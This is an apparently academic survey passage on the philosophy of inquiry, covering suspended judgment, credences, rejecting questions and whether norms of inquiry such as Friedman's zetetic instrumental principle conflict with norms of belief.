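Friedman's case for the converse, that everyone who suspends judgment is inquiring, is more tentative. Once you realise that Thomas Jefferson had no Ferrari, it is inappropriate to go on inquiring about what colour it was or to go on suspending judgment about it. This would make sense if suspending judgment kept the question on your agenda. Curiosity, wondering and deliberation also all aim at an answer, so an attitude that they all involve probably does too. The word "suspend" fits as well, since officials suspend a match for rain when they mean to resume it and otherwise cancel it. Friedman doesn't regard any of these points as decisive, and a reader could accept that inquirers suspend judgment without accepting the converse.

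### Inquiring without suspending judgment

The fourth step is the doubtful one. Masny observes that many attitudes conflict with knowledge without involving suspended judgment. For example, it makes no sense to intend to run a marathon in under an hour when you know nobody has come close, or to want to have lunch with your grandfather when you know he is dead. Inquiring into what you know may be wrong for an equally simple reason, perhaps that you already have what you are looking for.

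Masny also thinks the argument proves too much. Curiosity conflicts with knowledge too, so the same reasoning would show that inquiry always involves curiosity. His counterexample is a police detective with thirty years of service and mild depression. Assigned to a bicycle theft, the detective interviews witnesses and looks for connections because he wants to do his job properly, but he isn't at all curious about who took the bicycle. Friedman could answer that suspended judgment is a better candidate than curiosity because it is belief's traditional rival. But then wondering should be as hard to combine with belief as suspending judgment is, and it doesn't seem so to Masny. "Ada believes that her flight will be delayed and wonders whether it will be" sounds much less odd than "Ada believes that her flight will be delayed and suspends judgment about whether it will be".

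On McGrath's view, suspending means holding back. A baseball umpire who is trying to decide whether the last pitch was a strike is inquiring, but he is on the point of judging, so it seems wrong to say that he is suspending judgment. McGrath draws the same contrast for practical decisions, using characters from the television series *The Good Place*. Chidi struggles to choose a coffee, but in McGrath's version he is really trying to decide, so he isn't suspending his decision. Eleanor is suspending hers when she is about to order for Michael and stops to ask him what he wants.

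The umpire resembles an example from Friedman (2013), in which someone two minutes into thinking about a question has considered it and has no belief, but hasn't yet suspended judgment. Friedman (2024) withdraws this claim in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*. She now thinks the example was appealing because people usually suspend judgment after reflecting briefly, while they take in the question and search their memory for the answer. If they find nothing, they may open the question, and they then begin both to inquire and to suspend judgment. The umpire is past this brief reflection, so she has to say that he is suspending judgment until he makes his call. That is acceptable if "suspending judgment" means being undecided but wrong if it means holding back, and ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour either meaning.

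Another kind of counterexample would be an inquirer who isn't undecided at all. In *On Interrogative Inquiries Without Suspended Judgement and Doxastic Neutrality*, Flamini (2024) reviews several that other philosophers have proposed and finds none decisive.

- A taxpayer believes that she is due a small refund but asks someone to check her return. She may only be trying to confirm *that* a refund is due, rather than asking *whether* one is.
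- A scientist favours one hypothesis and puts most of her effort into testing it. She may not believe it yet.
- An exam candidate knows when Marie Curie was born, but panics, goes blank and searches her textbook. Her knowledge is still in her memory but isn't guiding her thoughts, so she may be suspending judgment for the moment.

Flamini designs a case to avoid these replies. Jana is a staunch atheist. She believes that there is no sound proof of God's existence, but she admits that she could be wrong and finds the problem thrilling, so she sets out to see whether she can find one. Whenever she meets a new argument for God, she assumes that it fails and looks for the mistake. Her belief therefore guides her the whole time, but she is trying to find out whether anything can overturn it, not to confirm it.

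Friedman has a possible reply, because she allows that a person can believe an answer and suspend judgment at once, though such a person is in conflict with herself. But Jana doesn't seem confused in the way that the owner of the lost keys is. She could calmly explain that she believes there is no such proof and is checking whether there is. Her real question might also be where each argument goes wrong, which is compatible with her atheism. That would fit her method but not her reason for using it, which is to see whether any argument survives. So it seems possible to inquire without being neutral. Whether one *ought* to inquire into what one already believes is a separate question.

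### People who stop looking

McGrath agrees that suspended judgment has questions as its objects, since we suspend judgment about *whether* it rained and never suspend judgment *that* it rained. But he denies that suspending judgment is "inquisitive", meaning that it involves being favourably disposed towards getting an answer. Suppose your evidence is so messy that further thought gets you no closer to an answer, and you decide to come back to the question next year, when better evidence may be available. You have then suspended both judgment and inquiry.

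As Friedman replies, this doesn't refute the broad thesis, because inquiring in her sense doesn't require activity. She models inquiring on curiosity, and a person can be curious about something all her life without ever doing anything to find out.

McGrath therefore gives a case that also lacks curiosity. You have to judge whether someone should lose their job, and a report with decisive evidence is coming next week. You worry that you will jump to a conclusion before then, so you resolve not to think about the question, and even make yourself incurious about it until the report arrives. McGrath thinks you are still suspending judgment, and that losing your curiosity was a good way to do so.

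Friedman disagrees. She distinguishes suspended judgment from the "null state", in which a person neither believes an answer to a question nor has any attitude to the question, like the readers who had never thought about de Gaulle's walk. If a genie removed all your interest in whether the person should be fired, you would be back in the null state, which is also what you should want, since keeping an attitude to the question would be an odd way of not thinking about it. If some mild interest remains, you can still be suspending judgment, which fits her account.

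People give up on some questions for good. No one will ever find out, for example, how many times Henry VIII ate custard in 1512. Masny argues that if suspending judgment involves aiming to judge, then it is inappropriate to suspend judgment on questions one thinks are impossible to answer, just as it is inappropriate to intend to jump across the English Channel. But Friedman sees nothing wrong with being deeply curious about the custard, or with a detective who is still curious how a thief escaped even though every lead has failed. McGrath agrees that a person can reasonably wonder about something she knows she will never find out, though he thinks she can't rationally *inquire* into it. Since a person can want to know something without hoping to find out, hopeless questions are not a serious problem for Friedman's broad notion of inquiry.

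Indifference is a harder problem for Friedman. A woman might conclude at twenty that nobody can tell whether God exists, and not care about the question afterwards. If asked at sixty, she would still say she is agnostic. On Friedman's account, she is suspending judgment only if she still has some interest in the question, and otherwise she is in the null state. Friedman doubts that intuition can decide such cases, and argues instead that maintaining an attitude takes mental effort, which nobody would have reason to make for a question that didn't interest them at all. This seems to underestimate how many beliefs and credences people keep without having any use for them. McGrath mentions a person who has a stored credence of 0.4 that a neighbour's middle name was Alfred, though she doesn't care at all whether it was. An old agnosticism could persist in the same way.

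McGrath's preferred account treats suspending judgment as postponing it, which means not judging now and aiming to judge once some condition is met. This explains why "The FBI report on the oil spill comes out tomorrow" is a good reason to suspend judgment about the cause of the spill today. As *suspension in inquiry* points out, traditional views hold that the attitude you are justified in having now depends on your current evidence, so it is puzzling that better future evidence should matter. It is less puzzling if suspending judgment is a decision about when to judge.

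The woman who gave up at twenty isn't postponing anything, so she doesn't fit this account either. In *Being neutral*, McGrath distinguishes agnosticism, inquiry and suspension of judgment as three ways of being neutral on a question, and argues that only agnosticism is a genuine doxastic attitude, in the same family as belief. Agnosticism doesn't involve the will, and someone can be agnostic just by having an intermediate credence. It seems to describe her best, because it gives her a stance on the question without assuming that she still wants an answer or plans to look for one.

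The ancient sceptics do not help in choosing between Friedman and McGrath, because both quote Sextus Empiricus. Friedman quotes his statement that the sceptics "are still investigating", while McGrath quotes his definition of suspension of judgment as "a standstill of the intellect".

### A coin and a lottery ticket

Two simple examples suggest that suspended judgment is more than a middling credence, even if agnosticism can be just that. They also suggest that a full list of someone's credences would not show which questions she has open.

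A referee tosses a fair coin and covers it with his hand. One captain watches the hand, waiting to learn which side will kick off. A spectator who also saw the toss has turned away to talk to a friend and doesn't care how the coin landed. Both have a credence of 0.5 that it landed heads, but the question of how it landed is open only for the captain. The same number even helps to close a related question, since both can answer "one half" when asked what the chance of heads was before the toss.

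Suppose a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner has been drawn, but the result isn't out yet. Two people each hold a ticket and have a credence of 1/10,000 that it has won. One puts her ticket in a drawer so that she can check it in the evening. The other decides that his has lost and throws it away. Whether the ticket won is an open question for her and a closed one for him, although their credences are identical. So a question can be open when the credence is extreme, or not open even when it is perfectly balanced.

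The "Lockean Thesis", which *precise credences* describes, identifies belief with credence above some threshold, usually well above 1/2 but below 1. If the threshold is 0.99, the first ticket holder believes that her ticket has lost, because her credence in this is 0.9999. But by the same rule she should believe of every ticket that it has lost, and these beliefs together contradict her knowledge that one has won. This lottery paradox is the main objection to identifying belief with high credence.

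McGrath also describes a newcomer to a technical field who may have so little idea about some disputed point that he declines to form any precise credence, yet still suspends judgment. Conversely, a credence of 0.4 about a neighbour's middle name, merely stored in someone's mind, doesn't seem enough for suspending judgment. Even when a question is live, a middling credence may not determine someone's stance on it. In *Rejecting the Question*, Rosa (2025) considers someone who is 0.75 confident that it will rain later, and is inclined to deny both that this person believes it will rain and that they are on the fence about it.

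Friedman has a more technical argument against identifying suspended judgment with credences between 0 and 1. Suppose there are infinitely many possibilities and nothing favours any one of them. Each must then get a credence of 0, because if they all got the same positive credence, however small, the total would be more than 1. Yet it seems permissible to suspend judgment on a possibility when there is no evidence for or against it. If so, a person may suspend judgment even where her credence must be 0. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) replies that this argument conflates two notions of rationality and two ways of lacking evidence, and that once these are separated, it is either invalid or relies on implausible premises. The coin and lottery ticket examples don't depend on this argument, since they involve finitely many outcomes and ordinary evidence.

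A defender of the credence view could accept this account of the captain and the spectator but say that both are suspending judgment and only the captain is also curious. Part of this disagreement is about words, and McGrath's term "agnostic" would suit both of them. But whichever terms we use, the credence doesn't determine whether the question is open. A system that recorded a perfectly accurate probability for every proposition would still not have recorded which questions, if any, it was trying to answer.

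### Questions with no true answer

All the stances so far assume that some answer to the question is true, but you can also reject a question. Rosa's example is the question of how bananas fly. You reject it because bananas don't fly, so you neither believe that they fly by flapping their wings nor are undecided between wings and some other method. You also reject the question of when David Hume wrote the *Critique of Pure Reason*, because Immanuel Kant wrote it. According to Rosa, to reject a question is to treat it as if none of its direct answers were true. "Bananas don't fly" corrects the question rather than directly answering it, since a direct answer would have to explain how bananas fly.

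These questions have false presuppositions, but Rosa thinks that people can also reject simple yes-or-no questions. For example, Lewis Carroll never tells us whether Alice, from *Alice in Wonderland*, likes porridge, and one may think that there is no fact of the matter and reject the question. Most of us don't know whether Arnold Schwarzenegger likes porridge either, but we assume that he does or he doesn't, so we can be undecided about it. Someone who regards Jack as borderline bald may also reject the question whether he is bald. Philosophers who hold that every proposition is either true or false will say that this is a mistake, because one of the two answers is true. They can still agree that other people take this stance, just as they can agree that some people believe the Earth is flat.

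Rejecting a question is different from suspending judgment about it. Someone who suspends judgment about whether Schwarzenegger likes porridge thinks that either answer might be true, whereas someone who rejects the question about Alice rules out both answers. A person who suspends judgment can also sincerely ask the question, but a person who rejects it would say "There is no answer to that question". Rosa therefore denies that rejection is an interrogative attitude, although it is a stance on a question. Rejection also differs from thinking that a sentence is too ambiguous or meaningless to express a question, since someone who rejects the question of whether Jack is bald understands what would make "Jack is bald" true.

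To be accurate, a believer needs the option of rejecting every direct answer to a question. If she had to choose among the direct answers about when Hume wrote the *Critique*, any date she believed would be wrong, and if she suspended judgment, she would be treating some date as possibly right. Probabilities don't avoid the problem by themselves, because if her credences in the listed dates had to add up to 1, she would have to give some false answers a positive credence. She must also be able to assign credence to the possibility that none of the dates is right, and if she knows that Kant wrote the book, she should give that possibility all of her credence. If an AI returned "no prediction" both for this question and for the one about Schwarzenegger, it would be unclear whether it lacked evidence or had found that there was nothing to predict.

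Rosa allows that rejecting a question may just be believing, in a relaxed sense, that it has no true direct answer. If so, a system that only forms beliefs can reject questions without being curious or planning to judge later.

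## When the rules of inquiry conflict with the rules of belief

In the central example of *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Friedman is in the window business and needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts them, which takes an hour of concentration. During that hour, she could learn many other things by looking at the people and taxis around her. She could also use what she already knows to work out what time it is in Shanghai, for example, or whether she has jogged more than ten thousand miles in her life. She does hardly any of this, because it would make her lose count.

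She is doing what she should as an inquirer, but she ignores most of her evidence for an hour, and epistemologists don't usually recommend that. She fails to form well-supported beliefs and misses knowledge she could easily have, although she believes nothing against the evidence.

Friedman explains why she should keep counting with a rule she calls the zetetic instrumental principle, or ZIP. According to ZIP, if you want to figure out a question, you ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. This is the familiar idea that people should take the means to their ends, applied to the end of answering a question. It conflicts with two permissions:

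- If you have excellent evidence for a proposition, you may judge that it is true.
- If you are in a position to come to know something, you may come to know it.

"Judging" here means forming a belief. The permissions look too weak to cause trouble, since neither requires anyone to believe anything. Friedman knows of no epistemologist who denies them. The permission about evidence follows from two common assumptions, that excellent evidence justifies you in forming a belief and that you may do whatever you are justified in doing.

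### How the clash arises

Suppose the count takes an hour and is due at five o'clock, so she has no time to spare after four. At half past four she feels like working out how far she has jogged. Friedman's reasoning applies to that moment as follows.

1. She wants to know the number of windows by five, and she can find out in time only if she keeps counting.
2. By ZIP, she ought to keep counting.
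3. She can't keep an accurate count while working out her mileage, so working out her mileage is a way of not counting.
4. If she ought to do something, she may not fail to do it. So she may not work out her mileage now, or form the belief she would reach by doing so.
5. But she has excellent evidence about her mileage and is in a position to know it. By the two permissions, she may form that belief now.

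Step 4 treats "ought" and "permitted" as duals, meaning that O(A) is equivalent to ¬P(¬A), where O stands for "ought" and P for "permitted". For example, having to go to class tomorrow amounts to not being allowed to miss it. Friedman thinks she could avoid this assumption by stating ZIP as a ban on failing to take the necessary means.

Step 3 assumes that the two acts are incompatible. She can count without shutting out every sight and sound, but at some point they distract her. Even if concentrating on the windows left her with no perceptual evidence about the street, she would still have the evidence in her memory, and ZIP also rules out shifting her gaze to get more. The incompatibility, and so the conflict, depends on human limitations. Friedman allows that a creature with far greater powers of recording and processing might count, watch the street and draw out the consequences of everything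 it knew, all at once.

The deadline matters because without one she could work out her mileage now and count the windows later. Friedman therefore restricts the argument to urgent inquiries, which are common enough. For example, someone who wants to borrow a torch to mend a fuse needs to know whether the neighbours are home now. Friedman also assumes that the inquirer has good reason to want the answer and isn't pursuing other questions at the same time. The "ought" in ZIP covers only considerations about inquiry. If the window factory phones about a welding accident, the person counting windows should probably stop, but for reasons ZIP doesn't cover.

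The last assumption concerns the scope of "ought" in ZIP. Friedman uses the narrow-scope reading, on which she ought to take the necessary means if she wants to know the number. On the wide-scope reading, she ought either to take those means or to stop wanting to know. Friedman thinks this does very little to resolve the conflict. The wide-scope rule would still forbid her to work out her mileage while wanting to know the number, and traditional norms of belief don't forbid that combination. And if she really needs the number, giving up the goal isn't acceptable, so she ought to count.

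### From permissions to requirements

She doesn't violate either permission by counting, because not using a permission breaks no rule. But the rules are still incoherent, just as a museum's rules would be if they both allowed and banned photography in the same room, even if no visitor ever took a picture.

But many epistemologists think that good evidence can *require* belief, and if they are right, she has to violate either a norm of inquiry or a norm of belief. Friedman also considers norms about which beliefs to have, not just which to form, and this gives four cases.

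| Traditional norm, given excellent evidence about her mileage | Result when ZIP requires her to keep counting |
|---|---|
| She may form the belief | She both may and may not form it |
| She ought to form the belief | She can't do both of the things she ought to do |
| She may have the belief | She may have a belief that she may not acquire |
| She ought to have the belief | She ought to be in a state that she may not get into |

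The last two results are less severe. Working out the mileage would distract her, but merely knowing it wouldn't, so ZIP doesn't directly forbid the state of knowing it. Friedman argues that the norms still come close to conflicting here, because the best explanation of why someone ought to form a belief is usually that she ought to have it. If norms on acts and norms on states are linked in this way, a contradiction about acts carries over to states.

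The requirements are easier to give up than the permissions. Nobody could form every belief her evidence supports, so perhaps no norm demands it. Friedman considers whether the requirements could instead be ideals, so that a person does better epistemically the more she learns of what she is in a position to learn. But then someone who spent the whole hour watching the crowd could come close to the epistemic ideal while learning nothing about the one question she had set out to answer.

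### One set of norms for belief and inquiry

Friedman sees four ways to respond. We could accept incoherent norms, deny that ZIP is epistemic, deny that it is a norm of inquiry, or give up the permissions. She chooses the last and admits that it has drawbacks.

Friedman's case rests on what she calls the unity of the epistemic and the zetetic, the thesis that the two sets of norms are the same. Traditional norms of belief cover what to do with evidence once we have it. People also want to know how to get the evidence they need, and it seems arbitrary to limit epistemology to the moment of belief. ZIP can be epistemic even though it is about means and ends. Plenty of epistemologists think we should follow our evidence *because* doing so is a means to truth or knowledge, and they don't conclude that following the evidence is merely practical. Friedman also asks why anyone should conform to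 norms of belief if they aren't norms for finding things out.

Without the permissions, people are still sometimes permitted to follow their evidence, but not always. Friedman suggests that a revised theory would permit beliefs that serve one's inquiries in the right way. This still has an odd result. Suppose that instead of working out your share of a restaurant bill, you eavesdrop and learn that a diner at the next table had 28 people over for Thanksgiving. You now know this. If knowledge requires justified belief, and a belief is justified only if you were permitted to form it, then you were permitted to form this one. But ZIP implies that you weren't. If we keep ZIP, we must therefore also reject at least one of those two principles about knowledge and justification, though both are fairly plausible.

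Falbo raises a worse problem, in which the success of an inquiry depends on a belief that goes against the evidence. Enzo is a scientist whose colleagues dislike him because he is rude and inconsiderate, and he has overwhelming evidence of this. In the past, worrying about this has made him too depressed to work. Through wishful thinking, he convinces himself that he is the friendliest person in the lab, and his research goes well. If we should judge beliefs by whether they help inquiry succeed, Enzo's belief looks rational, but it is obviously irrational.

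One reply is that everyone has a standing goal of believing what is true, and Enzo's belief conflicts with that goal. But the window counter presumably has the same goal, and on Friedman's account counting takes priority over it. Falbo sees no reason why Enzo's research shouldn't take priority too. Friedman considers keeping a separate ban on believing without good evidence. On a unified theory, though, the ban would need some basis in inquiry, and Enzo's inquiries go better without it.

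Domínguez presents a dilemma. Either we accept the unity thesis, rebuild the norms of belief and explain how epistemologists got them so wrong, or we keep the old norms and explain why the arguments for unity fail. Domínguez takes the second option, partly because of two cases. Erika is out for a walk with nothing to do. She wonders whether her favourite film is showing that evening, and reads on the cinema's reliable website that it starts at eight. Eric is an estate agent with five minutes to check a property for problems before two buyers arrive. He starts wondering about the same film, looks at the same website and forms the same belief, and the buyers arrive before he has checked the bathroom.

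Eric has obviously done something wrong. But if ZIP is epistemic, his *belief about the film* was epistemically impermissible and Erika's wasn't, although they had the same evidence and used the same method. The only difference is that Eric's job made another question more urgent for him. Philosophers already debate whether practical stakes can affect how much evidence a belief needs. Domínguez points out that the influence here would be far more extreme, since no amount of evidence about the film would have made Eric's belief permissible. It would also be very unstable, because a person's priorities can change from one minute to the next.

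A defender of Friedman could naturally answer that Eric shouldn't have been *looking up* the film, but that nothing is wrong with what he believes about it. That answer gives up part of the unity thesis, because it judges the belief and the inquiry by different standards.

### Accuracy as a shared aim

Both sets of norms might still come from the value of accuracy, meaning how close a person's beliefs or credences are to the truth. Norms of belief would then favour the beliefs that best promote accuracy, and norms of inquiry would favour the actions that best promote it, such as running an experiment or taking a degree. The same mathematics of expected value would apply to both.

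Carr argues in *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief* that it gives the wrong results for both. A biologist finds an isolated microecosystem with its own plants and animals. If she observes it, she will remain very uncertain about much of what it contains and how it will change. If she burns it to ash instead, her present and future beliefs about it will almost certainly be far more accurate. So if good inquiry is whatever best promotes accuracy, she is required to burn it.

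Carr adjusts the case to meet several objections. Ash is disorderly, so there may be a lot about it that the biologist can't predict. Carr therefore has her turn the whole system into a diamond and bury it in lead-lined concrete. Observing the system might teach her general laws of biology, which would make many of her other beliefs more accurate, so Carr supposes that there are many similar systems and that the others would reveal the same laws. Observation would also teach her how the system develops when left alone, which she could never learn after destroying it. But much of the system would stay hidden even if she observed it, and it would go on changing unpredictably long after her death, so she may still gain more accuracy than she loses by destroying it.

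A parallel case concerns belief. Suppose the biologist knows that believing she will burn the system would cause her to burn it. Forming this belief would make her beliefs more accurate overall, but it seems absurd that epistemic rationality should require this.

According to Carr, one can end up with true beliefs by discovering truths or by creating them, and only discovery is valuable in inquiry and belief. The line between the two can be blurred. If you ask your partner whether they want dumplings, they may guess that you do and come to want them for that reason, so your question partly creates the answer. But such borderline cases don't mean that inquirers should aim to create truths.

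Some defenders of the accuracy view accept similar results about beliefs that make themselves true, because they think nobody should turn down a true belief they can have without giving anything up. Such a result is harder to accept in the microecosystem case, since burning the microecosystem destroys most of what a biologist would have wanted to find out. So a person's overall accuracy isn't a reliable measure of how well she inquires. Norms of belief and norms of inquiry may both be about fitting the mind to the world, but telling people to maximise accuracy doesn't capture what that involves.

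### Judging the belief apart from the decision to form it

Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, grants that ZIP is epistemic and revises the norms of belief instead. Under the revised norms, if you have excellent evidence for a proposition *and take a stance on it*, you may believe it. With such evidence, you ought either to believe the proposition or to take no stance on it. Neither norm covers whether to take a stance.

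Some reasons for the change have nothing to do with inquiry. A duty to believe whatever the evidence supports would often require someone to form two beliefs at once when she can only form one. It would also require her to believe many trivial things, because anyone with excellent evidence that it is raining also has excellent evidence that either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. The conditional requirement avoids both problems.

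It also removes the clash with ZIP. Haziza's example is Beth, who is working out what she owes at a restaurant. She complies with both ZIP and the conditional norms by ignoring the next table. If she has begun to form an opinion about the next table and can stop, stopping satisfies both. If she can't stop, ZIP doesn't require her to, because the argument already assumes that people are only obligated to do what they can.

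The conditional permission must mean only that, if Beth takes a stance, belief would be a suitable one. If taking a stance were enough to make it all right for her to form the belief, the contradiction would return as soon as she got distracted. Similarly, a waiter may tell a driver that red would go well with the beef if she is having wine, but that doesn't make it all right for her to drink.

If Beth does get distracted, she may be wrong to form her belief just then, but she would have no reason to give it up after paying the bill, because the evidence would still support it. Haziza compares her to a student who breaks the rules of an exam by using his phone to take a picture of himself. He wasn't allowed to take the picture, but it doesn't follow that he isn't allowed to have it.

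This is a good reply to another of Domínguez's cases. Marcus should be at home finishing a school assignment, but he is sitting on a bench when he sees a man run into number 12. Police looking for a pickpocket arrive, and Marcus tells them where the man went. If ZIP made it epistemically wrong for Marcus to form that belief, it is strange that he may pass it on and that the police may rely on it. Domínguez considers the answer that only *forming* the belief was wrong, but rejects it because, as Friedman says, it is uncomfortable to allow people beliefs they weren't allowed to acquire. But the exam case has the same structure and isn't especially uncomfortable. Marcus was wrong to be watching the street, but what he saw there is still good evidence.

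Haziza's solution is less conservative than it looks. To accept it, traditional epistemologists who think it is *always* permissible to gain knowledge have to give up that view, as Friedman wanted.

### Different questions about the same person

Thorstad reaches a similar position in *Inquiry and the epistemic* by comparing belief with intention. Mudge passes a drowning child and tosses a coin to decide whether to save him. It lands heads, so she saves him. She ought to have intended to save the child, as she did, but she ought not to have decided by tossing a coin. In the reverse case, a lone lifeguard sees a dozen swimmers caught in a riptide and goes straight for the nearest one. A closer look would have shown that someone else was in greater danger, so she ought to have intended to save that person first. But with so little time, she was right to decide quickly.

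Thorstad calls the things we can evaluate, such as an intention or the process that led to it, "focal points". Verdicts on different focal points can differ without contradicting each other, and the same is true of verdicts on belief and inquiry. A detective who ignores a murder witness to watch a bird flying strangely outside the window inquires badly, but his beliefs about the bird may be perfectly rational. On this "focal point view", norms of belief and norms of inquiry apply to different things, and we have to accept the tension between them. Thorstad adds that leading evidentialists have said explicitly that their theory covers what to believe at a given time, not how to inquire. He thinks it would take very strong evidence to show that epistemologists were wrong about their own subject for half a century.

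Falbo objects that norms of inquiry can apply to beliefs as well. Enzo's research goes well because he *has* the belief that people like him. If having it is a necessary means to answering his questions, then ZIP seems to favour a belief that his evidence forbids, and both verdicts are about the belief itself. Thorstad discusses a similar case, a laboratory head who will be less productive if she learns that her employees dislike her. He holds that shutting herself off from the evidence may be a rational strategy for inquiry, while believing that they love her is irrational. The two verdicts then concern different things, but only if ZIP applies to what she does to acquire or keep a belief and never to the belief itself. The wording of ZIP does not include this restriction, so the restriction needs an argument.

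On the focal point view, Friedman is also partly right. Her two permissions are about *forming* beliefs, and Thorstad rejects a permission to inquire one's way to any well-supported belief whenever it conflicts with ZIP. But he denies that evidentialists were committed to such a permission.

### Inquiry as a social practice

Fleisher, in *Epistemic Practices*, explains why one system of norms might contain both kinds of verdict. A basketball player who shoots when she should have passed may still take an excellent shot. Similarly, the window counter can decide whether to form any belief about the colour of a passing cab, and if she does, the belief can be good or bad. ZIP applies to the decision, and the evidential permission applies to the belief. She ought not to form any belief about the cab while counting, but if she does, it should be that the cab is yellow.

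Fleisher groups the rules of inquiry with the rules of belief because both are internal rules of epistemic practices. An epistemic practice is a social practice that aims at goods such as truth, knowledge and understanding, and produces them reliably enough. Examples include the sciences and the everyday practice of telling one another things. Communities need shared rules about what counts as evidence and how much is enough, but they have some freedom in choosing them, so anthropologists and physicists can have different standards.

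This theory explains how epistemic norms can be useful and still seem to apply to people who don't care about the truth. Suppose Sara is avoiding spoilers for a film when a reliable friend blurts out that the villain is the hero's father. She didn't want to know this, but it would be irrational for her to believe that the father is someone else. Fleisher compares the practice of promising, which exists because it is useful, although people aren't free to break a promise whenever that would be more useful. Norms of inquiry can work the same way. Archer, an archaeologist, could contribute most by investigating whether a style of pottery is Inuit in origin, but he joins the many researchers pursuing a Mayan origin because the weather is nicer where they work. We can criticise him as an inquirer even if he doesn't care where the pottery came from.

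A common complaint about such theories is that they create too many kinds of norm, since cooking mince pies is also a social practice and would have its own. Fleisher accepts this and replies that we care more about epistemic norms because truth and knowledge matter more to us than mince pies. Harmful practices are a more serious difficulty. A research field might be fairly reliable and still have racist rules of evidence, and the theory shouldn't imply that following those rules makes beliefs justified. Fleisher answers that such rules conflict with the core rules that make the field reliable, such as following the evidence, and so aren't part of the *epistemic* practice. This seems right about the cases, but it gives the core rules a special status. A critic could then ask whether people should follow the evidence because their practice requires it, or whether the practice is good because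 it requires them to.

### Inquiry as a practical matter

Falbo argues more simply that the norms don't contradict each other because ZIP is practical. Counting windows is a sensible means to an end, like brushing one's teeth, except that here the end is knowledge. If every means to knowledge were epistemically required, hungry inquirers would have an epistemic duty to eat a sandwich, because people think better when they aren't hungry. Falbo borrows this example from the philosopher Sophie Horowitz.

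On this view, the permissions can stay the same. The window counter is epistemically permitted to work out her mileage, but she is not practically permitted to do so. Such conflicts are familiar. In an example from Robert Nozick, a mother hears courtroom evidence that convinces everyone else of her son's guilt. The evidence supports believing that he is guilty, but the belief would make her miserable, so she may have a practical reason to avoid it.

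Friedman points out that, on the practical reading, practical norms would regularly forbid us to form epistemically impeccable beliefs, and so would have considerable influence over what we should believe and when. Falbo can accept this, since it follows from the fact that forming beliefs takes time. Friedman also asks why anyone should conform to norms of belief, which is harder to answer if those norms have nothing to do with inquiry. Falbo suggests that the answer may not need to appeal to our goals, because norms of belief, like moral norms, may apply to people whatever they want.

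Domínguez tries to accommodate more of Friedman's view by distinguishing the *correctness* of a belief from the *authority* of the norm that makes it correct. A belief might be correct because it fits the evidence, whether or not anyone has asked the question it answers. But the norm might have authority, meaning that it gives people a reason to care about it, only when they are trying to find something out. A stray belief about a passing pigeon would then be correct, though its correctness would matter little. This explains why norms of belief matter to inquirers without making ZIP epistemic. But it doesn't fit Sara's case well. She has no wish to know how the film ends, so the norm should have no authority over her, but if she disbelieved her friend for no reason, she would seem just as irrational as anyone else.

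There is also a case that some norms of inquiry are neither epistemic in the old sense nor simply practical. Carr mentions painful experiments on live octopuses, which some scientists regard as good inquiry but wrong all things considered. Two experimental designs can also be morally equal while one is better inquiry. Falbo could reply that "better" here means only that the design is a better means to an answer. Carr also argues that norms of inquiry have no special class of acts to govern, because everything we do provides evidence. Eating tacos, for example, provides evidence that the salsa hasn't gone off. So if the norms of inquiry have their own subject matter, they must involve a distinctive kind of evaluation. This argument is weaker, because we can distinguish eating the tacos for lunch from eating them to find out about the salsa.

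Thorstad has changed his position on this point. In *Inquiry and the epistemic* he counts a norm as epistemic if it derives from the value of goods such as true belief. A duty to gather evidence can therefore be epistemic, but ZIP is at most partly epistemic because it also depends on what the inquirer wants. Falbo objects that a rule about grocery shopping doesn't become gastronomic by promoting good food. Thorstad's next paper on the subject, from 2022, is titled *There Are No Epistemic Norms of Inquiry*.

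### A flawless believer who never investigates

In a 2003 passage that Falbo quotes, Thomas Kelly imagines a being who at every moment believes all and only what it is epistemically rational for her to believe, but who constantly fails to do the thinking needed to reach her cognitive goals. Kelly's point is that someone can be perfectly rational in what she believes and still be very bad at pursuing those goals. The views above disagree about what kind of failure this is.

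For Friedman, the being's failure is epistemic. She wants answers and doesn't take the means to them, so she violates ZIP even if her beliefs are faultless. Haziza's reconciliation allows the same verdict, since it grants that ZIP is epistemic. For Falbo and Domínguez, her failure is practical, and she has nothing left to improve in her epistemic rationality. On the focal point view, she believes rationally but inquires irrationally, and whether to call that failure "epistemic" is a further question. Fleisher would count her failure as epistemic if the being takes part in a practice whose rules call for investigation.

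Kelly's being has goals. ZIP wouldn't apply to a flawless believer who had none and didn't want to find anything out, because it applies only to people who want an answer. Friedman stresses that there will be other norms of inquiry, including some about starting one, so she might still violate one of those. Falbo doubts that epistemology should require people to investigate questions they don't care about. Other norms already give people some reasons to do so. For example, a person can have a practical reason to find out whether her gums are healthy even if she would rather not go to the dentist. On that view, a believer with no questions has a failing only if something else she needs, or owes to other people, depends on an answer.

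Fleisher's account can be stricter, because Archer's indifference doesn't excuse him. But Archer has taken up archaeology, and it is less clear what the rules of a practice would require of someone who never joined it. Carr allows that nonstop research would be best purely as inquiry, so anyone who never investigates falls short of that ideal. But so does anyone who spends an evening rewatching a familiar film, which Carr thinks is perfectly reasonable.

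## Whether one may inquire into what one already believes or knows

Kelly's flawless believer does badly because she wants answers but doesn't seek them. If instead her beliefs already answered everything she wanted to know, many epistemologists would say she shouldn't inquire, because her questions would be settled. Others reply that careful people often check what they already know, and that they are right to do so.

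### How an answer closes a question

Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, imagines three versions of Inspector Morse, the fictional Oxford detective. In each, someone has shot a doctor through her window, and Morse searches the scene and interviews witnesses. In the first, he is trying to find out who killed her. In the second, he killed her himself and knows it, so he isn't curious about who did it and is only pretending to inquire. In the third, an enemy has planted false memories in his mind and false evidence in his flat, so he wrongly believes that he is the killer. Friedman finds it just as hard to think of this Morse as wondering who did it. So even a false belief seems to close a question.

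The guilty Morse may lack curiosity only because he wants to hide the crime, so Friedman adds a crooked Morse who has learned the killer's name from gangster friends. This Morse wants the case properly solved, but he can't let his partner find out how he knows. He isn't wondering who did it either.

Someone who has forgotten where she put her keys may wonder where they are even though she knows, but it is much harder to imagine her wondering while fully aware of what she knows. The same is true of believing a contradiction, or of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Friedman takes this pattern as a sign of incoherence. The ignorance norm forbids having an interrogative attitude toward a question while *knowing* its answer. She now adds a rule, "Don't Believe and Inquire", that one ought not to inquire into a question while *believing* a complete answer to it.

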